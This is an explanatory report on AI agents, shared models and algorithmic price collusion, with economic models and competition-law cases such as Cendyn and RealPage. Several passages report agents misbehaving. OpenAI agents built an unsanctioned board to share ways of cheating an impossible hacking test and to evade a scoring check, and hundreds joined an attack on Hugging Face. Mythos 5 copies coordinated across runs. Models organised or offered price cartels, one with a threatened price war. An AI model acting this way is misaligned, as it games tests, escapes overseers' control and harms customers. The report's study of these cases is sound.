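A common format for AI agents' offers could help both buyers and cartels. If every offer lists the price, delivery charge, discounts and refund terms in separate fields, a buyer's agent can compare hundreds of offers in seconds. But if sellers must also publish those offers, their rivals can see every discount. Sellers could instead send each customer a private offer in the standard format, which would keep most of the benefit for buyers and give a cartel much less help.

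### The Fashion Originators' Guild

The members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America made women's clothes and fabrics in the 1930s, when neither patents nor copyright protected their designs. They agreed not to sell to any shop that also sold copies. About 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate, according to the US Supreme Court's 1941 decision. The Guild sent people into shops to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and audited its members' books. Members that sold to a blacklisted shop faced heavy fines.

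The boycott was powerful because an individual shop could hardly replace the members' dresses. In 1936, members sold more than 60 per cent of women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more.

The Guild had a plausible purpose, since easy copying may discourage designers. But customers who wanted a cheap copy had no say, and the designers' own organisation decided what counted as a copy. Several of the Guild's other rules had little to do with originality. It limited the discounts members could give, stopped them from selling directly to the public, and helped regulate which days shops could hold special sales. The Court ruled against the Guild. Anyone judging a standard that agents have written could likewise look for rules that don't serve its stated purpose.

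### Who controls the agents' protocols

The best-known standards for AI agents cover formats rather than quality. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI models a common way to use outside tools and data. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) to let agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Both protocols began on the path that Farrell and Simcoe call "following a leader".

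Google gave its protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. Anthropic did the same in December, when it founded the Agentic AI Foundation there with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anyone may use either protocol without asking a competitor for permission, so a firm would find it hard to exclude a rival through the format itself. But large technology companies still provide much of the money and many of the engineers, and small sellers have little influence over changes to the protocols.

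Governments have mostly left setting these standards to industry. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and open protocols and funds or conducts research on agents' security and identity. NIST standards are generally voluntary, so the initiative does not by itself require companies to open their systems to rivals.

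Companies have already published competing formats for purchases. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026. A seller may have to support both, but this is less work if software can translate between them.

None of these protocols guarantees that a seller is careful. An agent that uses A2A publishes a card listing its skills, but its owner decides what goes on it. A digital signature can prove who published the card, but not that its claims are true. Much like the buyers in Akerlof's market, buyers then cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, and the careful sellers will leave unless somebody checks quality.

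The protocol is therefore less likely to shut sellers out than a directory or shopping assistant that chooses which offers a buyer's agent sees. A newcomer could follow every published format and still find no customers because the directory lists only agents that have passed an expensive inspection. If established sellers run that inspection, they have the same reason as the professions in Leland's model to make it too strict.

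## Shared knowledge and shared models

A directory of approved sellers also stores knowledge, so each buyer's agent doesn't have to test every seller itself. Agents that run on the same model share knowledge even without a directory, since they all start with what the model learned in training.

### Knowledge as a commons

A commons is a resource that a group shares, such as a pasture or a fishery. When one boat lands a tonne of fish, the other boats have a tonne less to catch. Knowledge mostly doesn't run out like this, and Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, argue that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. But people can still harm a knowledge commons by using it without contributing, restricting access to it, or adding bad information.

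Suppose a trial order to test a supplier costs $10, and the result would save each of 20 buyers $2. The test is worth $40 to the group but only $2 to the buyer that pays for it, so nobody runs it. The group could require each member to test one supplier a month, but somebody has to write and enforce that rule. Hess and Ostrom (2003) point out in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that these jobs create the same problem, because members who leave them to others benefit just as much.

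AI agents may reduce the problem by making tests cheaper. If a test cost $1, a buyer would run it for its own benefit and could share the result for almost nothing. But a buyer that competes with the other members has a reason to keep a good supplier to itself.

Pooling also changes how mistakes spread. If 20 buyers each test a supplier and each test is wrong 10 per cent of the time, about two of them will misjudge it. If they all rely on one shared test, usually nobody misjudges the supplier, but one time in ten all 20 do. The average number of mistakes is the same, and the group runs 19 fewer tests. Running five tests and going with the majority would cut the error rate to less than 1 per cent, but only if the tests fail independently. Five copies of one model that read the same misleading invoice may all make the same mistake.

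If the pool wrongly lists a bad supplier as good, the next customer will find out. But if it wrongly lists a good supplier as a cheat, the mistake goes undiscovered because nobody orders from that supplier. Similarly, a Q-learning program can stop trying a profitable price after a few unlucky results.

A rival may also add false entries on purpose. To test whether Claude models notice lies, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Even a careful agent needs overlapping reports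 to catch a liar, so false entries are hard to detect in a pool with only one report on each supplier.

### Do agents find more when they share?

The 45 agents that searched for software flaws for Anthropic could share what they learned on a forum. Each had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and together they covered 15 open-source projects. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents, which could not communicate, to different sections of the code. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of cost.

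| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The agents with a forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But the independent agents had to search the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws found by the agents with a forum were elsewhere. On the core code alone, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. If half of their 266 flaws were in the core code, the agents with a forum used about 200,000 tokens per core flaw, still fewer than the independent agents. However, the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so a gap of this size could be luck.

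Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. The forum may have helped the agents choose where to search, and they also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To find out how much the forum contributed, Anthropic would need to give independent agents the same freedom without the forum.

The agents with a forum missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A group that follows its own best leads can neglect places that look less promising. Buyers that share a supplier list might likewise do better if a few of them ignored it and tried new suppliers.

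Sharing knowledge should help agents more when the evidence is scattered. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that one agent can find a flaw that sits in a single piece of code, and he expects coordination to matter more when agents have to connect separate findings. For example, if a supplier overcharges ten buyers once each, each buyer might think it was an accident, but they would see a pattern if they compared invoices.

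### A message board that nobody asked for

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up an unsanctioned message board to share knowledge during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

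Agents kept contributing to the board. Early on, many posted questions and requests, but most later messages contained information and ideas. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the group. The agents also developed rules for dividing the work, with terms such as "owner", "hold" and "veto", and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

These agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete, so they all needed another way to get a passing score, and an agent that found one could help the rest without losing anything. Competing sellers rarely have such a common aim, but they all benefit from higher prices.

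Agents also used the board to spread a mistaken belief. They thought, and told newcomers, that the scoring software would check how they had reached their answers. They spent much of their effort trying to get around this check, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built it. The belief came from reading a paper about the test, so an agent working alone might have made the same mistake, but on the board hundreds of agents planned their work around it.

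Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set up another. He also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

It is harder to say how often agents would do this elsewhere. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, and Anderson thinks they were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident is still good evidence that agents can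 build a shared channel when nobody has given them one, so a marketplace operator cannot assume that sellers' agents are unable to communicate just because it provides no chat.

### Facts that only one member knows

A pool of knowledge is useful only if members contribute what the others don't know and pay attention to what the others contribute. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know three points in favour of the first supplier, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. If the points are equally important, the second supplier is better, with four points to three. But each agent initially knows three points for the first supplier and only one for the second, so the group will pick the wrong supplier unless its members share what only they know.

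Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic gave similar choices about hiring, investments and property to groups of four agents, with 400 runs for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. Their discussions apparently did little to correct the misleading picture everyone started with. Anthropic compares this with research on people, who often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the group has reached a consensus.

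Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would probably help here, but it would make them easier to fool in the test with the lying scout. Anthropic therefore doubts that just making agents more or less trusting would solve both problems. Each agent could instead write down what it knows before seeing the others' views. This would not help with an agent that wants to keep its information secret, as a competitor might.

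### The same ideas from the same model

Agents running on the same model may also have little to tell each other. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, agents could write about anything, yet several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, where agents had to work together and each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

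A bad judgement can ruin a supplier if every buyer repeats it. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how people rejected by one decision-maker can face rejection everywhere when decision-makers share parts of the same system. Similarly, a popular model that flags a supplier's honest invoices as suspicious could shut that supplier out of a market without any buyer telling another to avoid it.

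Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. Firms may also have good reasons to act differently on the same advice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to rank promising compounds. They would not all pursue the top compound, because only one company can patent it.

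This argument is convincing for drug companies, since a company that copies its rivals may end up with nothing. It is less reassuring about prices, because two sellers that follow the same advice to charge a high price both earn more than if they both charged a low one. Neither has an obvious reason to question the advice.

### Sharing costs and plans

Rivals can help each other keep prices high by sharing facts about their own businesses, even if they never discuss what to charge. Suppose supplying a subscription costs each of the two software sellers $2 instead of nothing. Their joint profit is then highest when both charge $13. If one seller's cost falls to zero, they should lower that seller's price to $12 and keep the other at $13. But a seller that sees its rival drop from $13 to $12 cannot tell whether the rival's costs have fallen or the rival is cheating. It may start a needless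 price war or let a cheat go unpunished. If the two share their cost records, it knows which response is right.

In Anthropic's pricing game, the first-round message warning against a price war also pointed out that all the agents paid the same wholesale price. Once everyone knew this, no seller could excuse a low price by claiming lower costs.

Sharing plans makes it safer to raise a price. If both subscription sellers have no costs and charge the competitive price of $8, one that raises its price to $12 alone earns $96 a round instead of $128 until the other follows. If it can announce the increase a month early and withdraw it when the other doesn't respond, it loses nothing by trying. Customers would pay more if the plan worked, though they may appreciate the advance notice.

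Rules that require sellers to publish prices could expose undercutting, as the Sugar Institute's code did. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) predicts that compulsory real-time price reporting will therefore raise prices, and that markets with many products and unstable demand will stay more competitive. These predictions are theoretical, and published prices also help buyers find cheaper sellers, so the rules could raise or lower prices overall.

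### Rival sellers with the same adviser

If sellers all ask the same adviser what to charge, their prices can move together without any exchange of information between them. Before pricing algorithms, rivals often needed an explicit agreement to achieve this. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that algorithms trained on similar data, or built on the same model, can make firms' predictions move together without such an agreement. Cao and Hu report that Alibaba already uses a language model as a shared adviser, recommending prices to sellers on its marketplace Xianyu.

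Cao and Hu built a mathematical model of two sellers that ask the same language model for advice. Each seller charges either a high or a low price. The table shows one version of their example, with the first seller's profit listed first.

| | Second seller charges high | Second seller charges low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| First seller charges low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

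The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the low price is always the better choice for each seller alone.

In each round, the language model leans towards either the high or the low price. Its price preference is the probability that it leans towards the high one. Cao and Hu use "output fidelity" for the probability that a given seller then charges the price the model leans towards. Fidelity is lower if the model's answers are more random or if sellers sometimes ignore them.

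After several rounds, the developer retrains the model on the results. If sellers that charged the high price earned more on average than those that charged the low one, the model's preference for the high price rises; otherwise it falls. The next table shows what the developer would see if the preference started at 50 per cent.

| | Fidelity of 70% | Fidelity of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both sellers charge the same price | 58% | 74.5% |
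| Average profit at the high price | 2.37 | 2.62 |
| Average profit at the low price | 2.63 | 2.38 |

At 85 per cent, the high price looks better only because a seller that charges it usually has a rival that received the same advice. A seller that switched to the low price alone would still earn more. Retraining attributes the effect of shared advice to the high price itself, so the model will recommend that price more often.

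If r is half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, the high price can take hold only when fidelity is above

(1 + √((2 − r) / r)) / 2

In the example r is 1.5, so the threshold is about 79 per cent. Below it, the model always ends up recommending the low price. Above it, the outcome depends on the initial preference. At 85 per cent fidelity, a preference that starts below about 15 per cent falls to zero, and one that starts higher settles at about 85 per cent. Each seller then charges the high price in about 74 per cent of rounds and earns 2.74 on average. The occasional low prices make the pattern harder for an authority to spot.

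Firms may raise fidelity for sensible reasons. They often turn down the randomness in a model's answers to get consistent advice, which also makes two rivals more likely to be told the same thing. Ignoring some of the advice lowers fidelity. Suppose the model's answers match its leaning 95 per cent of the time. If sellers follow the advice in four rounds out of five and otherwise toss a coin, fidelity is 86 per cent. If they follow it in three rounds out of five, fidelity is 77 per cent and the high price cannot last.

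Cao and Hu also found that infrequent retraining makes the high price more likely. They simulated 20 runs for each retraining schedule, with a fidelity of 85 per cent and a starting preference of 50 per cent. When the developer retrained the model after every round, 15 per cent of runs ended at the high price. This rose to 95 per cent with 16 rounds between updates and 100 per cent with 64. Comparisons based on more rounds are less noisy, so they rarely push the preference down by chance.

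Cao and Hu connect this to the 6 to 12 months that developers typically take between major updates, but such long gaps also make the process slow. With the step sizes in their simulation and plenty of data for each update, the preference would take about ten updates, or five to ten years, to rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Developers would replace the model several times in that period. Cao and Hu did not estimate the step sizes from real training, so the true process could be faster or slower.

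The retraining also requires the developer to learn which prices sellers charged and how well they did. Cao and Hu cite default settings that let developers train on users' conversations, and suggest that a developer could treat a seller's continued use of its advice as a sign of success. But the Anthropic policy they cite is part of its consumer terms, and a firm would probably run its pricing software through a business account. A specialised pricing service is more likely to get this feedback, because it already collects sales data from its clients.

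A shared model could recommend high prices without any feedback if it had learned to favour them before any seller used it. Cao and Hu cite Robinson and Burden (2025), who found that language models cooperated about 98 per cent of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation, but only 37 per cent when the same rules described an imaginary world. This suggests that a model giving real pricing advice may start with a strong preference for high prices. Not every model has this preference, since in Lee's single-model markets DeepSeek sellers' profits stayed much closer to the competitive level than those of Gemini or Claude sellers.

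When Cao and Hu revised their paper in June 2026, they dropped "collusion" from the title and renamed the paper *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. The new title fits their model better, because the sellers in it don't watch their rivals or punish price cuts. Who, if anyone, is responsible for the high price is a question for competition law.

The revised paper also predicts that using different AI providers will lower prices. Lee's experiments with mixed markets support this only weakly. The first version gives one possible reason: models from different companies learn from much the same books and websites, and some companies train their models to imitate a competitor's. Cao and Hu have not yet worked out what happens with more than two sellers. A single low price could then disrupt the pattern, but one adviser could also influence the whole market.

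The high price in this model would be easy to undercut, because a seller that charged the low price for a few rounds would see its profit rise and face no retaliation. A firm can try this without knowing what its rival's software does. But it may never think to try if the advice already seems to work, and changing prices by hand takes staff time and disrupts the automation the firm paid for.

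## How competition law treats prices and standards set by agents

Two sellers can both overcharge without contacting each other, either by following the same pricing advice or by reacting to each other's prices. Their customers lose as much as they would to a cartel charging the same amount. Competition law treats these cases differently because it mostly depends on how the sellers arrived at a price rather than how high it is.

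### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide a market are illegal per se, which means that nobody has to prove they did harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

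Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the EU's Court of Justice explained that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. The UK's equivalent is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998.

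Sellers are still allowed to watch their rivals and respond. If one of the two software-subscription sellers emails the other to suggest charging $12, and both then do so, they have fixed a price. If each reaches $12 just by watching the other, they have normally broken no law, although customers pay $4 more than the competitive price in both cases.

US judges and economists use "tacit" differently. Judges speak of a "tacit agreement" when they infer an agreement from the firms' conduct, and such an agreement can be illegal. In economics, tacit collusion means that sellers only watch and react to one another, which is usually legal.

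Legal scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether sellers that follow each other's prices have made an agreement. Donald Turner wrote in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals when it sets a price. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a seller that raises its price and waits has in effect made an offer, which its rivals accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

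### Agents that send each other messages

If Sol, Opus and Kimi had run vending machines for three real companies, their $2.15 agreement would have been ordinary price-fixing, even though Sol broke it at once. In *Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960), a US appeals court upheld the conviction of car dealers who had agreed on a price list as a starting point for bargaining, though no dealer had to follow it.

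The law can therefore condemn an agreement that barely affected prices and permit pricing without communication that costs customers far more. The Gemini agents that talked in Portuguese about raising prices mostly charged less than the competitive price. Lee's Claude sellers exchanged no messages and captured 79 per cent of the monopoly gain. The Gemini agents would still have caused their owners more legal trouble, although customers who paid less than the competitive price would have little basis for claiming damages.

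Software can also carry out an agreement that people made. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, then used pricing software to keep to the deal. The CMA calls this kind of conduct "unambiguously illegal".

An agent's proposal to collude can also create legal risk when nobody accepts it. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of a rival, Braniff, told him to raise fares by 20 per cent and promised to follow the next morning. Braniff's head recorded the call and did not agree. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the US government instead sued American for attempting to monopolise the market. The Federal Trade Commission has since treated similar invitations as unfair competition. Fable 5's offers to GPT-5.5, which never accepted them,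 would carry the same risk.

A firm can also risk liability for collusion if it receives a message and does not object. In 2009 the operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking platform, told travel agencies through its messaging system that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. The software then applied the cap unless an agency took extra steps. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court may presume an agency took part in the collusion if it knew about the message and did not object. The court added that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

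An AI agent normally processes everything it receives, so its owner would find it harder than a person with a crowded inbox to claim that a message was missed. The *Eturas* ruling does not settle whether the owner knows what its agent has read.

### A deal the firm never asked for

Opus 4.6 organised its vending cartel without being told to collude. If an agent did the same for a real shop, the owner might first learn of the cartel from an investigator.

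Firms have been held liable for employees who broke competition law against instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers that had not paid towards a campaign to attract conventions, although his manager had told him not to. The court upheld the company's conviction because he had acted within the scope of his job.

US law generally treats a program, including an AI agent, as the tool of whoever uses it. That probably puts the firm in a worse legal position than if the agent were an employee, because what a firm does with a tool is its own act. But US courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and no court has settled whether two programs can have one when no manager knew what they were doing. Prison sentences seem unlikely in such a case, because a criminal conviction for price-fixing requires intent.

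Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot avoid liability by blaming its algorithm, because the algorithm remains under its control. Liability may be harder to judge when a firm rents its pricing agent from an outside supplier. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a contractor helping one bidder for a Latvian food contract used that bid to prepare the bids of two rivals. The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

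Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, likewise expect authorities to ask whether a firm could have predicted or prevented what its agent did. A firm's claim to be surprised that its software proposed a cartel is weaker now that Anthropic and Andon Labs have published their experiments, at least if the firm used a model that colluded in them. The claim would be stronger for a firm that used Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which did not collude in four games.

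If the law excused owners who did not know their agents were colluding, firms would have a reason not to check. Each subscription seller earns $144 a round at $12 and $128 at the competitive price, so each would then gain $16 a round by leaving its agent's messages unread. However, a small shop cannot test a model for collusion nearly as well as the model's developer can. This is a good reason to make developers share responsibility, but a weaker reason to let the shop keep the profit.

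Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, doubts that the law can be enforced against autonomous agents, because it is "virtually impossible" to detect the basis for their decisions. This seems too pessimistic for agents that negotiate in writing. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers left a complete record of their price floors, which is better evidence than investigators usually get from a private meeting between managers. His doubt is more justified for agents that never write to each other.

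### Rivals that use one supplier's software

US courts describe hub-and-spoke coordination as a wheel in which the software supplier is the hub, each client is a spoke, and an agreement among the clients is the rim. Without a rim, there is no price-fixing agreement between competitors.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, whose GuestRev software recommends room prices. According to the guests, Cendyn advertised that clients accept 90 per cent of its recommendations. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices.

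The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers the western states, rejected this claim in August 2025. The judges compared Cendyn to a market researcher. If several hotels learn from the same researcher that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

In Cao and Hu's model, a seller would earn more by undercutting its rival, which supports the judges' view of incentives. But prices stay high because both sellers follow the same advice, so an incentive to compete does not guarantee competitive prices.

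The judges left open two questions that matter for AI agents. They said their analysis might change if the software had shared the hotels' confidential information. They also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. GuestRev's clients could override its recommendations, although some let it upload prices automatically. The second question would arise if a supplier's agent set prices that its client could not change.

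The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel’s Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, objects that the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling creates a class of agreements that escape the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the hotel guests' appeal in April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). This does not mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

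Three months later, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let a case about the same software go ahead in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026). Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the software processed each hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy together with its rivals'. They also alleged that hotels needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used the override, and that a Cendyn executive had encouraged casino-hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

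Parallel pricing alone would not have been enough to show a conspiracy. US courts also look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Casino-hotels traditionally kept rooms cheap because guests spend money on gambling. According to the guests, the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. A hotel acting alone would seem to have little reason to do this, since fewer guests means fewer people in its casino.

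These figures are weaker evidence than they look. US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over the same three years, so room rates rose by only about 9 per cent after inflation. The pandemic may also have changed who was travelling. The court had to assume that the guests' allegations were true and decided only that they made an agreement plausible, so the guests still have to prove there was one.

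Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* describes an arguable split between the courts. In Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the law firm Arnold & Porter argues that the rulings are largely compatible, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim of an agreement and had not alleged pooled data. The second reading is more convincing, since the Ninth Circuit said that shared confidential data might matter. Holland & Knight (2026) likewise find that claims now tend to survive if competitors supplied confidential data that the software pooled, and to fail otherwise.

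### What RealPage agreed to change

Pooled data was also the issue in the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused RealPage of using confidential data from competing landlords and of building in features that limited rent cuts. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

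Under the settlement, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent for a particular flat, which the Justice Department (2025) calls runtime operation. RealPage may train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old. It may not use models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

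Suppose the building next door has 30 empty flats and its owner quietly offers a month's free rent. Before the settlement, according to the government, RealPage's software could have used those facts when advising you on rent. Now it can use them only if they come from public sources, or for training once they are a year old. That should make secret discounts safer for landlords who want to compete. But landlords may still all use the same software, trained on the same old data, and the settlement does not stop similar advice from pushing their rents in the same direction.

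RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Newsday reported when the settlement was announced. North Carolina is continuing its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settled cases produced no ruling on whether using the software was illegal.

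The CMA is stricter about confidential data than US courts have been. It warns that a firm may break the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if the firm never sees that information and nobody tells it that the information was used. A supplier that uses such information to advise rivals may be liable too. In the US, exchanging information is not illegal per se, so a plaintiff has to show that the exchange harmed competition or helped the firms to agree.

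### California and New York

Several US states and cities have passed laws on shared pricing software, most of them only for rented homes. California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*). It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The data need not be confidential. If both subscription sellers ask the same language model for a price and give it each other's public prices, the model could arguably meet this definition.

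*Business and Professions Code § 16729* (Counsel Stack, 2026) prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which California law already prohibited. It also prohibits coercing somebody to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. Using the algorithm is not in itself illegal. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but legislators dropped that ban (Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025).

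The coercion rule is the new part, because it requires no agreement. Its reach is uncertain. A supplier that cut off clients that rejected its prices would probably break the rule, but one that only scored clients on their overrides might not. Opus 5's offer of wholesale discounts to rivals that charged its preferred prices looks coercive because it came with the threat of a price war. But the rule would apply only if those prices had come from a common algorithm.

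AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but does not have to rule out that the sellers acted independently. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* describes the federal standard as stricter. The difference is smaller in some courts, since the Third Circuit also asked only whether an agreement was plausible.

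New York's law covers only residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*), but it is tougher within that market. Since December 2025, landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects data on prices, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or other terms. A court can therefore find a violation without evidence that the landlords contacted each other. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech and covers software that uses only public information.

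Oruc thinks such laws punish innocent choices, because competing firms may all choose the same product simply because it is good. He is right that a product's popularity doesn't prove collusion, but a landlord who innocently picks the best software for his own building can still contribute to higher rents across a city. New York's definition is based on the pooling of landlords' data, which is a more precise test than popularity, although it will also cover some software that never raised rents.

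### Agents that only react to each other

These laws mostly do not cover agents that neither share a supplier nor exchange messages. If the German petrol stations' margins rose because their programs had learned not to undercut each other, a court would still need evidence of an agreement between the owners.

The CMA says that the Chapter I prohibition applies to a "predictable agent", software that follows a price leader and punishes price cuts, only to the extent that the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. The CMA can also open a market investigation, which requires neither. It then examines whether features of a market harm competition, and can order changes without showing that anybody broke the law.

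In 2014, for example, the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, concluded that Britain's three largest cement producers were coordinating, without having to prove that they had agreed to do so. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, restricted the publication of market data and stopped producers from sending customers general announcements of price increases. The same approach could deal with pricing agents, but it is slow and the firms pay no fine, so it does little to deter others.

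The OECD considered a wider definition of agreement in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). A court might find an offer and an acceptance when one program briefly raises its price, another responds, and they repeat this until they settle on a price. Posner had suggested much the same for human sellers. But competing programs also adjust to each other until their prices settle, so this pattern alone may not show an agreement.

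### Should the law ban certain algorithms?

The economist Joseph Harrington argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that courts look for communication because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but that they can examine a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it prices and recording its responses. He therefore proposes that the law prohibit pricing algorithms that sustain high prices through reward and punishment, whether or not anyone communicated.

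Harrington suggested a way to work out which pricing algorithms to ban, but did not offer a finished list. Researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets and look for features that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. They could then ban those features in the simulation and check whether prices fall and whether the ban also blocks programs that help customers.

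A ban on punishing price cuts is hard to write because punishment can look almost the same as ordinary competition. Suppose both subscription sellers charge $12 and one cuts its price to $9. A rival that wants to punish the cut might return to the competitive price of $8, while a rival that cares only about this round's profit would charge (24 + 9) / 4 = $8.25. Banning sellers from matching price cuts would be no better, because a rival that matches the $9 price responds less aggressively than a competitive seller would. The rival's original $12 price is more suspicious, since $9 would have earned it more that round, but it may only have misjudged demand.

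Tran and Yu's later results both support and complicate the proposal. Their test detected that GPT-5.2 matched price cuts for the sake of later profit, but a single sentence in the prompt removed that behaviour, so a regulator could not approve a model once and trust every firm that uses it. Some of their trained agents enforced a high price only when they faced a copy of themselves. A ban would have to specify which other agents each agent is tested against, and two firms could each own an agent that passes the test on its own but colludes with the other firm's agent.

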